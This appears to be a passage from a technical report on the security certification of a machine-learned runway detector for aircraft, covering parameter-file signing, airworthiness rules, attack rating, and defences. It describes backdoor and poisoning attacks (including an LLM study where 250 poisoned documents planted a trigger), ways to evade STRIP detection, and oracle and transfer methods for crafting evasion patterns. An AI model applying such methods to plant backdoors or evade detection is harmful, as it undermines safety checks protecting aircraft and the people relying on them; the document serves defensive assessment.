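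A third standard, ARINC 645-1, sets security requirements for the loaders themselves. Compliant loaders can verify signatures, resist tampering and keep logs for investigators. AIA urged companies to switch to them but set no exact compliance dates, because replacing a fleet's loaders is expensive. Two years earlier, AIA (2020) described a mix of software security mechanisms on connected aircraft. An applicant therefore cannot assume that every maintenance company will check the detector's signature, and should build the check into the aircraft's own equipment where possible.

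AIA's recommendations apply to large aeroplanes, large helicopters, engines and propellers. AIA says other industry organisations would have to endorse them for the light aircraft that carry the detector.

### What a signature cannot show

A valid signature shows that nobody has changed the file since the maker signed it, but it does not rule out tampering before then.

| When the attacker changes the file | Do the maker's tests use the altered file? | Does the signature check stop it? | What could reveal the change |
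|---|---|---|---|
| Before the final tests | Yes | No | Repeating the training and comparing the files |
| Between the tests and signing | No | No | Comparing fingerprints of the tested and signed files |
| Between signing and loading | No | Yes | The signature check |
| After loading | No | No | A fingerprint check during maintenance |

To prevent tampering between the tests and signing, the testers record the file's fingerprint, and whoever signs the file confirms that it still matches. This is harder when engineers convert the trained network into a more compact form for the aircraft's computer, as they often do, because the conversion changes the network's numbers and therefore the fingerprint. The maker then has to run the final tests on the converted file or keep a protected record of each conversion.

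Tampering before the final tests is much harder to find. A reviewer cannot tell an altered parameter from an original one, and the tests may not help either. Write *Δθⱼ* for the change to parameter *j*, and *hⱼ(x)* for the sensitivity of one corner coordinate to that parameter when the network processes picture *x*. For small changes, the coordinate moves by roughly

Σ *hⱼ(x)Δθⱼ*.

The attacker wants this sum to be zero for every test picture and large for one picture with a particular marker beside the runway. Four corners have eight coordinates, so 10,000 test pictures give 80,000 equations, and the picture with the marker adds eight more. If the network has five million parameters, there are over 60 times as many unknowns as equations. Such a system generally has many solutions, and any of them would hardly change the test results.

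This calculation makes the attack look easier than it is, because the approximation fails for large changes and the attacker needs the test pictures or a good substitute. The maker can hinder tampering by hiding some test pictures from everyone who can alter the model. But a tampered model may still give normal results on hidden pictures that lack the marker, so a good test score is weak evidence that nobody has tampered with the parameters.

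Repeating the training is a stronger check. Two teams could train the network on separate computers, from the same pictures and the same starting values. If the computers also perform every calculation in the same order, the two files should be identical, so comparing them would reveal a change made to only one. Graphics processors often add numbers in varying order, which causes small rounding differences, so the maker would have to fix the order and accept slower training. The comparison would not reveal poisoned pictures, because both teams would use them.

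A signature also doesn't show whether a file is the current version. If the maker retrains the detector to remove a weakness, the old file still carries a valid signature, so a mechanic could reload it by mistake or an attacker could reload it deliberately. Preventing this requires controlling which version goes in each aircraft, and that depends largely on the operator.

### The rules for aircraft in service

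DO-326A covers the period up to certification, including the handover of security information to operators. Its companion DO-355A, known as ED-204A in Europe, covers operation, support, maintenance, administration and decommissioning. EUROCAE's *Information Security Guidance for Continuing Airworthiness* (2020) explains that the 2016 working group had found a need for guidance on aircraft in service, but the committee writing DO-356A did not think this guidance belonged in that document.

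RTCA's *Information Security Guidance for Continued Airworthiness* (2020) also covers ground equipment and ground information systems connected with the aircraft's security. An organisation that subcontracts the work remains responsible for the aircraft's information security. Decommissioning is relevant to learned components because an attacker can study a second-hand detector. The maker's instructions could require owners to erase the parameter file before selling a unit.

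The holder of a design approval must supply instructions for continued airworthiness, which set out these duties for the owner. For the detector, the instructions might cover how to check the signature and confirm the installed version, and what to do if either check fails. In its 2024 proposal, the FAA writes that security procedures go beyond what such instructions usually contain, and that operators must follow them.

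US airlines need an aircraft network security programme for any aircraft with a cybersecurity special condition that requires operator action. The FAA's circular *Operational Authorization of Aircraft Network Security Program* (2023), AC 119-1A, describes one acceptable way to set one up and allows DO-355 as an alternative. The airline notifies the FAA at least 90 days before the aircraft is delivered and names a data security manager. Its manual covers loading devices, access to the aircraft software library, signing keys and the aircraft's conformity to its approved design.

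Software conformity checks keep old models out of the aircraft. The FAA suggests adding them to the maintenance schedule, and expects the programme to cover parts that airlines borrow from one another. Suppose an airline replaces a broken detector with a shared-pool unit that still contains last year's network. The signature is valid and the display works normally, so the mechanic would notice the old network only by comparing its version with the approved list.

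Airlines must also keep and analyse any security logs that the special condition requires. These would record failed signature checks and unusual logins, but not an evasion attack, because the attacker doesn't log in or load anything. The FAA also warns airlines against independent tests that tamper with a certified system, since these could make the aircraft unairworthy. An airline that wanted to know whether a newly published attack worked on its detectors would have to ask the maker, or agree with the maker on a test that didn't alter the system.

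Most owners of light aircraft would have no such programme, because AC 119-1A is for commercial operators and larger aircraft, but they may still have to follow the maker's security instructions. A draft circular from the FAA (2022) on managing software during maintenance applies more widely, including to maintenance under the general operating rules that private pilots follow.

### Transferring software and data

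The FAA's 2024 proposal would add explicit requirements for software and data transfers, but only for engines and propellers. The engine maker would have to supply procedures for transferring control software, monitoring software and data between aircraft, engines and ground systems. The FAA says that reprogramming and exchanging health data can create vulnerabilities.

The proposed clause covers transfers both to and from the engine, and both matter for a learned component that predicts engine wear. An attacker who alters an updated model on its way to the engine tampers with software. If the maker trains the next version on vibration data sent back from the engine, altering that data in transit poisons the new model.

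The corresponding text for large aeroplanes calls more generally for procedures that maintain the aeroplane's protection. It clearly covers loading a new parameter file into a runway detector on an airliner. It is less clear whether it covers pictures that the detector records in flight and sends back for retraining, because altering them on the ground doesn't affect the aeroplane's protection until the next update. Under EASA's concept paper, which is more helpful here, applicants should record the data they need for continuous safety assessment and ensure its integrity.

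### The Bombardier directive

A regulator can make a security fix compulsory through an airworthiness directive. A recent case concerns Bombardier's Global 5000, 5500, 6000 and 6500 business jets. The Department of Transportation attributes the American directive to discrepancies in the locking features on certain network interfaces. The remedy is to install locks that prevent unapproved physical access.

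Bombardier issued its first service bulletins with installation instructions on 20 July 2022. Transport Canada's *Airworthiness Directive CF-2025-03* (2025) made the fix compulsory in Canada two and a half years later. It was issued on 15 January 2025, took effect on 29 January, and gave owners six months to comply.

The FAA sent its own directive to all known American owners and operators in July 2025, without prior consultation, and it took effect on receipt. The FAA published it on 17 February 2026, making it binding on everyone, and owners and operators had until 4 September 2026 to install the locks. National Law Review's *The Federal Aviation Administration Adopts New Airworthiness Directive for Bombardier Inc. Airplanes* (2026) gives the FAA's estimates of 1,313 affected aircraft and a cost of $887 per aircraft, or about $1.2 million in total.

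The American deadline came almost 20 months after the Canadian directive and more than four years after the first bulletins. The Canadian directive does not mention an attack, and the regulators could have set shorter deadlines if they had considered the danger urgent. Even so, the locks were cheap, and the instructions for installing them already existed. A retrained network is easier to install than a lock, but the maker must first produce it and show that it is safe.

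### Whether protection degrades faster

EASA warns that the protection of a learned component may degrade faster than that of standard technology because there are no proven defences. This reasoning is incomplete because the rate of degradation also depends on how quickly attack methods improve. A weak defence can stay equally weak for years if attackers learn nothing new. EASA gives no measurements of how well defences work or how quickly attacks improve, and its wording ("may degrade") is suitably cautious.

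The warning is also too broad if it covers everything around the network. The signature on a parameter file lasts as long as the signature on any other program, but the network's own resistance to deceptive inputs may weaken faster. The parameters stay fixed after certification, while anyone with a copy of the file can keep searching for inputs that cause errors. A new search method can find such inputs for a network that passed every test at certification.

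Repairs to neural networks also differ from repairs to conventional software. Programmers who fix a buffer overflow can identify the faulty instruction and show that the new code checks the length. Retraining a network on examples of one attack lets them show that it handles those examples and similar ones, but not that they have removed the underlying weakness. People find new vulnerabilities in conventional software throughout its life too, so the difference is mainly in how confidently the maker can say that one is closed, rather than in how often problems appear.

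EASA asks applicants to define metrics, thresholds and evaluation periods for checking that their design assumptions still hold in service. The detector's maker should also test the current network against newly published attacks at fixed intervals, because data from normal flights cannot show whether the network is vulnerable to an attack that nobody has yet carried out.

### From a new attack to a retrained model

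Suppose a university group buys a second-hand runway detector, finds a pattern of sheeting that makes it place the runway well to the right of its true position, and publishes the method. Every aircraft with the same parameter file is then vulnerable, even though no one has broken into any of them.

Under Part 21, the maker must investigate a possible unsafe condition whether or not the sheeting counts as an IUEI. If it finds one, it proposes a remedy, in this case a network trained on correctly labelled pictures of the pattern. The times in the table are assumptions for a well-organised company, except the last, which is the six months Transport Canada allowed for Bombardier's locks.

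| Step | Evidence or approval affected | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the attack and judge its effect | Security risk assessment | 2 weeks |
| Photograph the pattern, label the pictures and retrain | Data sets and training records | 8 weeks |
| Repeat the tests | Performance, robustness and security evidence | 8 weeks |
| Obtain approval of the change | Design approval and security instructions | 12 weeks |
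| Load the new file into the fleet | Aircraft records and any network security programmes | 26 weeks |

The first aircraft would receive the new network after 30 weeks and the last after 56. Training might take only a few days of that time.

How long approval takes depends heavily on how the maker classifies the change. Part 21 treats a change as minor if it has no appreciable effect on characteristics that affect airworthiness, and as major otherwise. An approved design organisation can usually approve a minor change itself, while EASA has to approve most major ones. Retraining can change the network's behaviour elsewhere, so the maker would struggle to show that the effect is negligible without repeating most of the tests, even though it could argue that the detector's function, interfaces and operational design domain (ODD) are unchanged. EASA would probably want to examine at least the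 first such changes.

The security evidence needs revision for the same reason. In the change impact analysis that EUROCAE improved in ED-202B, the maker can argue that the evidence for the loader and the signing method remains valid because neither has changed. But the network's resistance to evasion has changed, so the maker must reassess it if the original assessment relied on it as a protective measure. The FAA made a similar demand in special conditions issued in October 2021, which require the procedures for operators to cover later modifications that may affect approved security safeguards.

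If the maker revises its security guidance, an American airline with a network security programme generally has 30 days to update the programme. The FAA then reissues the airline's authorisation with the date of the new guidance. This adds paperwork but need not delay the fix much, because the airline can prepare the programme update while it schedules the loading of the fix.

A single repair may not be enough. Assume that attackers find a new pattern every *T* weeks and that each repair takes *F* weeks to reach the whole fleet. If *F* is smaller than *T*, some aircraft are vulnerable for about

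*F* / *T*

of the time. With a repair time of 56 weeks and a new attack every two years, that is 54%. If a new attack appears every year, the next one arrives before the last aircraft has received the repair, and part of the fleet is always exposed. Faster degradation is therefore dangerous mainly because approval and installation are slow.

An order to switch the detector off in the meantime would shorten the exposure, and the FAA's direct notice to Bombardier owners shows that a directive can take effect on receipt. Switching off an advisory detector would mean a temporary loss of guidance. But if the detector were connected to an autopilot and required for landing at certain airports, the aircraft could not land there while it was off, perhaps for a year. The designer would do better to provide another means of landing from the start.

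## Whether attacks on a model can be rated and defences against them verified

The security process requires the applicant to rate how difficult each attack is and, under EASA's objective IS-03, to verify that its defences work. Security engineers have long experience of doing both for conventional equipment such as the altitude displays, but much less for the runway detector. Some of the tests available for the detector don't measure what the applicant needs to know.

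### A public scale for rating attacks

ED-203A scores attacks by preparation, opportunity and means of execution, but the point values are available only in the paid standard. Hub France IA's *Analysis of attacks on AI systems* (2026), which a French working group wrote for all industries, is a free alternative. It gives an attack one to three points on each of five factors, with more points for easier attacks.

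| Factor | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Weeks or months | Days to a week | Hours to a day |
| Resources | State or intelligence agency | Organised group | Amateur |
| Expertise | Advanced skills or purpose-built tools | Simple techniques or public tools | None |
| Knowledge of the system | Complete | Partial | None |
| Access | Privileged internal user | Internal user | General public |

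The rounded average is the attack's "technical ease". A total of 5 to 7 points means low ease, 8 to 12 medium, and 13 to 15 high.

The group rated poisoned training data and backdoors at 12 points each, one point short of a high rating. It rated evasion by an attacker who cannot see inside the model at 9. When the group published its analysis in January 2026, it had not yet written its sheets on corrupted parameters, substituted models or extracting a model by querying it, so tampering has no rating.

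The evasion sheet is inconsistent. It describes an attacker who knows neither the model's architecture nor its parameters, but gives one point for knowledge, the score for an attack that requires complete knowledge of the system. Giving three points for knowledge would raise the total to 11, which is still medium.

A more serious problem is that averaging lets several easy factors outweigh one hard one. Hub France IA rates an attack on a chatbot's document store as highly easy, with 13 points, although the attacker needs privileged access. An applicant who uses such a scale should check separately whether any single requirement would stop the attack.

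### Attackers who query or imitate the network

According to Lomas, ED-203A gives credit when an attacker needs insider knowledge. The maker of the runway detector might therefore rate evasion as difficult while the parameter file stays secret, but an oracle attack undermines that rating.

To design a harmful pattern, the attacker needs the sensitivities *gᵢ*, which measure how far a detected corner moves when one number in the picture changes. Someone with a second-hand detector and access to its corner output can find them by changing one number at a time. A picture contains 786,432 numbers, so this takes 786,433 runs, including one with the unaltered picture. At 30 pictures a second, the runs take a little over seven hours.

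An attacker who only wants to know where to lay sheeting can divide the ground more coarsely, into 400 squares, and vary three colours in each. This takes 1,201 runs, or 40 seconds. Real measurements would take longer because the attacker has to repeat them for many distances and viewing angles, but they might still take days rather than years.

Hub France IA recommends limiting how often users can query a model. This suits an online service, whose operator can block a customer, but does little for a detector that the attacker owns, because the detector must process many images a second to be useful. Hiding some of the output, as ENISA recommends, helps more, but the detector still has to show the deviation.

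An attacker may not need the detector to design an attack. Adversarial inputs designed for one network often work on another that performs the same task, which researchers call transfer. The attacker trains a substitute network on public pictures of runways, computes a pattern that fools it, and tries the pattern on the real system. Hub France IA describes evasion this way and cites research teams at Kaspersky and Palo Alto Networks, which attacked detectors of malware and its network traffic. Those attacks did not have to work through a camera, in changing light or as an aircraft approached, so they are weak evidence of how often a painted pattern would transfer.

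The simplified calculation for evasion shows why a rough copy may be enough. There, all *n* sensitivities had the same size *a*, and the attacker changed each number by *ε*. Let *q* be the share of sensitivities that have the same sign in the substitute as in the real network. A pattern computed on the substitute then moves the corner by about

*εan*(2*q* − 1).

If *q* is 50%, the substitute is no better than guessing and the effects cancel out. If *q* is 55%, the corner moves a tenth as far as it would with perfect knowledge. In the earlier example, that is still almost 9 pixels, compared with a tenth of a pixel for random noise.

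The applicant should therefore rate evasion as if the attacker had the parameter file. Cryptographers similarly assume that an attacker knows everything about a system except its key. A signing scheme can stay secure under that assumption, and its owner can replace a stolen key. Replacing a neural network, which has no key, means retraining and retesting it.

### How much data an attacker has to poison

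The difficulty of poisoning a model depends partly on how many training pictures the attacker must alter. If an attack needs 1% of the training set, poisoning a set of a million pictures means altering 10,000 of them, but if a fixed number is enough, a larger set offers no extra protection.

The best evidence that poisoning takes a fixed number of samples comes from language models. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text. Each document contained ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

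The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The team saw the same pattern when it fine-tuned models that were already trained. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack's success.

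The figure of 250 does not apply to the runway detector, which is much smaller, learns from images and outputs positions instead of text. Its backdoor would also have to work at changing distances and angles. Souly and colleagues tested only a few simple behaviours and left open whether more complex ones need more data.

It is unclear whether the detector would need more poisoned examples or fewer. Image networks usually train on the same pictures many times, so each poisoned picture influences the network repeatedly and fewer might be enough. But larger models tend to learn from fewer examples, which suggests that a small network might need more.

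The general pattern is more likely to carry over than the number. Pictures without the trigger do not contradict what the network learns from pictures with it, so adding clean pictures need not weaken the backdoor much. They may still give some protection, since Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text alone slowly weakened one of their backdoors.

In *STRIP*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) stamped a square on 600 of 50,000 training images of handwritten digits and labelled all 600 as the digit 7. The trained network read 99.86% of stamped digits as 7 and still classified 98.86% of clean ones correctly. Altering 1.2% of the training set was enough for that task, but the experiment does not show whether a smaller share would have worked.

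Research on object detectors is closer to the runway case. Hub France IA cites an attack called BadDet, whose trigger can make a detector miss an object or report one that is not there. Other researchers have used a ball or a printed T-shirt as the trigger. Physical triggers can be large and obvious, so a camera can pick them up more easily than the faint changes used in many evasion attacks.

The number of labels the maker has to check depends on whether an attack requires a fixed number of poisoned pictures or a fixed share of the training set. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of 250 poisoned pictures, a reviewer who recognises every poisoned picture they check must look at about 1,200 pictures in a set of 100,000 and about 12,000 in a set of a million. More training data may make the network more accurate, but it makes a fixed number of poisoned pictures harder to find.

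The maker can measure its own exposure to data poisoning. For objective LM-11, EASA suggests examining how the learning algorithm responds to disturbances in the training data, such as replaced pictures and labelling errors. Those disturbances are random, but the maker could also deliberately poison copies of its data with 50, 250 and 1,000 altered pictures, train a network on each copy and test whether the trigger works. If 250 pictures are enough, an attacker needs no more than that, and a more skilful one might need fewer.

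### The runway detector on the rating scale

The table rates eight attacks on the detector with the French scale. The points are illustrative and do not come from a real assessment.

| Attack | Time | Resources | Expertise | Knowledge | Access | Total | Ease |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion: attacker must steal the parameter file | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 | Low |
| Evasion: attacker buys a second-hand detector | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 9 | Medium |
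| Evasion: attacker copies a published pattern | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 13 | High |
| Poisoning: annotator must alter thousands of pictures | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 | Medium |
| Poisoning: annotator must alter 250 pictures | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 12 | Medium |
| Poisoning: outsider adds 250 pictures to a public collection | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 13 | High |
| Tampering: loader does not check signatures | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 9 | Medium |
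| Tampering: loader checks signatures | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 | Low |

Suppose the false deviation on the display counts as Hazardous, and the applicant accepts a Hazardous risk only if the attack's ease is rated low. Evasion is then acceptable only if the attacker has to steal the file. It becomes unacceptable once a used detector goes on sale, although the detector has not changed. If a university group publishes a working pattern, the ease rises to high. The applicant's rating at certification could therefore be out of date within a year.

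The number of pictures the annotator must alter changes the total score, but poisoning is rated medium ease in both cases. The result from language models would matter more if the applicant used public pictures. If an outsider had to alter thousands of those, the time score would fall to 1 and the total to 11, which would lower the ease rating from high to medium.

Tampering is different because the applicant controls the decisive factor, the signature check. An attacker must steal a key to pass it, and testers can confirm in a laboratory that the loader rejects unsigned files. The rating still assumes that the maker protects its key and that the loader has no exploitable flaw.

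Some disagreement between assessors is harmless on this scale, because a one-point difference on a single factor can change the category only of the attacks with 12 or 13 points. The largest shifts in the table come from changing the attack itself, for example by buying a used detector. Assessors who leave that attack out can agree on every point and still be wrong.

### Whether conventional ratings are any better

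Defenders of the existing process can reply that conventional security ratings also rely on expert judgement. Nobody can measure how likely a criminal is to infect a maintenance laptop, and the team that rated the altitude displays could have missed the buffer overflow in the loader. Hub France IA calls its own method "purely subjective" and warns that its scores for the time an attack takes are especially fragile, because attacks become quicker as people gain experience with AI systems.

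Subjectivity does not disqualify a rating. If regulators demanded measured probabilities, they could not certify altitude displays either. An applicant can also use rough scores to rank risks.

Experts who rate conventional attacks can draw on decades of recorded vulnerabilities and real intrusions, which gives them more to base their judgement on than experts who rate attacks on models. Hub France IA says that the known evasion attacks have so far been carried out by experts for research. Judgement is less reliable without feedback from real cases, and there may be no known criminal attacks only because few learned components are worth attacking.

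Experts rating an attack on conventional software can also base the rating on a defence of known strength, such as the loader's signature check. Adversarial training, in which developers add adversarial examples to a network's training data, provides no comparable barrier, because the next attack may need only a slightly different pattern.

The reply therefore supports using the existing rating process for learned components, but with less confidence in the results. An applicant could record a range of attack difficulty instead of a single score, and accept the risk only if it would still be acceptable for the easiest attack in that range. For evasion, that would usually mean designing the aircraft so that a successful attack does limited harm.

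### STRIP as a test for backdoors

The other judgement is whether a defence works. EASA's example of a test for poisoning is STRIP, which looks for pictures that contain a backdoor's trigger.

STRIP lays other pictures over the one under test, so that each result is a blend of two images. With a clean picture of, say, a handwritten 8, the blends confuse the network and it becomes unsure which digit it sees. If the picture contains a trigger, the network keeps giving the attacker's answer with confidence, whatever lies on top. STRIP measures the network's uncertainty as entropy. For *N* blends, with *yₙᵢ* as the probability that the network gives to class *i* for blend *n*, the entropy is

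*H* = −(1/*N*) Σₙ Σᵢ *yₙᵢ* log₂ *yₙᵢ*.

*H* is zero if the network is certain about every blend. The defender calculates *H* for many clean pictures and sets a threshold that flags only a small share of them, such as 1%. Any picture with *H* below the threshold is suspicious.

Gao and colleagues tested STRIP in 2019 on handwritten digits, small photographs of objects and animals, and traffic signs, using five combinations of images and triggers. When they set the threshold to flag 1% of clean images, STRIP caught every triggered image in four combinations and missed 1.85% in the fifth.

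These results are of limited use for the runway detector. Gao and colleagues designed STRIP to check each picture while the model is in use. If a detector processed 30 pictures a second, flagging 1% of clean pictures would produce a false alarm about every three seconds, unless further software filtered the alarms. STRIP also added 6.1 milliseconds to a 4.6-millisecond calculation in their traffic sign test.

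Another problem with using STRIP before service, as EASA suggests, is that the method can flag a trigger only in a picture that contains one, and the applicant does not know what the trigger looks like. STRIP would be more useful on the training pictures, because a poisoned set still contains the trigger. The detector's maker has those pictures, but a company that starts from a downloaded network usually does not have the data used to train it.

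STRIP is also designed for a network that chooses between classes, whereas the detector outputs corner positions. The maker could measure how much the corners move between blends, but it would have to show that this variant works. *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) gives reason for doubt. It studied image segmentation, in which a network assigns every pixel to a class, and found that the entropies of 250 clean and 250 poisoned pictures largely overlapped.

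Attackers have also learned to avoid STRIP, which relies on a trigger that works strongly on any picture. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that a trigger limited to certain classes could evade it. A year later, *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) described retraining a network so that clean and triggered pictures had almost the same entropy. The backdoor still worked on about 95% of triggered pictures.

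Two attacks from 2026 use other approaches. In *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack*, every picture gets its own trigger, and STRIP does not separate the poisoned pictures from clean ones. In *Low-ASR Backdoors*, the attacker weakens the backdoor so that blending disrupts it, as it would disrupt a clean picture, but this makes the attack somewhat less reliable. A trigger that worked in only a few frames might not get past the detector's tracking software.

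Good engineering can also make a defence less effective. *Like Oil and Water* (2025) tested STRIP on models trained to perform well on every group of images, including rare ones. No threshold caught the images with the trigger without also flagging clean ones, probably because this kind of training makes a model less confident in general. The maker of a runway detector would want good results on rare types of runway and could face the same conflict.

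Newer defences have not settled the matter. *REFINE* (2025) proposes one based on reprogramming the model. Hub France IA describes methods that reconstruct the trigger or prune the network as promising, but it gives removing a backdoor its lowest grade for effectiveness and rebuilding the model with clean data its highest. Passing a STRIP test is therefore weak evidence that a network has no backdoor. Reliable records of where the pictures came from and who changed them are stronger evidence, if someone has also checked the labels.

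### What certified robustness guarantees

For evasion, an applicant can test the network with attacks or try to prove that no attack of a certain size can succeed. Such a proof is called certified robustness. One simple form uses a number *K* that limits how strongly the output can react to any change in the picture. For one corner coordinate,

| *f(x + δ; θ)* − *f(x; θ)* | ≤ *K* ‖*δ*‖, where ‖*δ*‖ = √(Σ *δᵢ*²).

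If the aircraft can tolerate an error of *t* pixels, no change of size ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *t* / *K* can cause a larger shift. This includes changes that no tester has thought of, so no number of passed tests can establish it.

But the guarantee may cover very little. In the simplified network from the evasion example, *K* would be 0.05. If the aircraft tolerates a shift of five pixels, the guarantee covers changes up to a size of 100. Each pixel has three colour values, and paint that alters each value by 40 reaches that size after six values. The guarantee therefore covers a painted patch of two pixels.

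The bound can also be far too pessimistic. Paint that covers 1% of the picture and changes each number there by 40 has a size of about 3,550, so the formula allows a shift of up to 177 pixels, but the direct calculation gave 18. The formula assumes the worst possible distribution of the change over the whole picture, whereas an attacker with paint can change only the part that shows the ground. A proof limited to the painted patch would be about ten times tighter, but the maker would first have to establish where an attacker can put a patch.

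Finding *K* is also difficult. A simple method multiplies together the largest possible amplification of each layer in the network. If the figure for each of ten layers is double the true value, the product is 1,024 times too high. More exact methods examine the area around a single picture. EASA considers formal methods promising but notes that in current research they are limited to local evaluations of this kind. An applicant could prove something about the surroundings of 10,000 test pictures and still have proved nothing about a picture taken on a later approach.

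Even a tight certificate does not rule out several attacks. It limits how far the output can move, but does not show that the original output was correct. If an annotator shifted every label by the same distance, the network could be stable but wrong. The certificate does not cover backdoor triggers larger than the certified change, or decoy runways, which would be much larger. It also covers only one set of parameters, so it no longer applies after an attacker tampers with the file or the maker retrains the network.

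Converting the network for the aircraft's computer also changes its parameters. EASA's guidance has a small gap here, because it lists adversarial test cases for the trained network but not for the converted version that flies. It does require the applicant to verify that conversion has preserved the network's defined properties. The applicant should either make resistance to attack one of those properties or repeat the attacks on the final file.

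EASA also suggests using mathematical optimisation to imitate an adversary, then retraining the network on the harmful pictures the optimisation finds. This is a practical way to improve the detector, but for the final verification the maker needs attacks the network has not trained on.

### Deciding when the evidence is sufficient

EASA expected further help with robustness from a two-year research project by Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. The project's results appear in EASA's *MLEAP*, published in 2024. The researchers worked on three aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic controllers' speech, finding damage in photographs of aircraft, and avoiding collisions between drones and other aircraft.

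Their task on robustness concerned corrupted or naturally noisy data rather than an attacker who searches for the worst case. Their distinction between changes to individual pixels, objects and whole scenes is still useful for security. For the runway detector, sensor noise is a pixel-level change, sheeting beside the runway is an object-level change and a decoy runway is a scene-level change. A proof about pixel-level changes would not, in practice, cover the other two.

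The project's researchers also identified more than 15 factors that affect whether a data set is complete and representative. None of the tools they tried could isolate even some of these factors, and experts had to interpret the results of every method carefully. If experts struggle to judge ordinary data quality, an applicant should not expect a tool to verify that nobody has poisoned the data.

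The draft standard prEN 18282 deals more directly with attacks. According to SIST, it entered its formal enquiry in May 2026, with publication forecast for January 2027. It sets out measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each type of attack. Its definition of model poisoning includes manipulating a model's parameters, so it covers a tampered parameter file as well as poisoned data.

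The draft has separate clauses on testing resistance to poisoning, on adversarial testing and on what testers should assume the attacker knows. These are the right subjects for the runway detector, whose rating changes completely if the attacker has a copy of it. The draft is also meant to provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure is adequate, but its clause on acceptance criteria for tests is less than a page long, which leaves little room for numerical limits suited to everything from recruitment software to aircraft.

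The draft's principles also leave considerable discretion. A provider may substitute another measure for a technique that is not reasonably attainable, if it justifies the choice in its documentation. The draft also states that it does not guarantee protection against all possible attacks. EASA would still have to decide how much evidence a Hazardous effect requires.

EASA and the applicant could settle that question for one project by agreeing on a test in advance. For example, the applicant could give an independent team eight weeks with a copy of the detector and its parameter file. The team would try to find a pattern that shifts the displayed path beyond an agreed limit without triggering an alert. The pattern could be no more than ten metres across and would have to be on land that the public can reach. This resembles the penetration test of the altitude displays. If the team failed,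 the applicant would have evidence that the detector resists attackers with similar skill, time and equipment. The applicant would have to repeat the test when better attack methods appeared.
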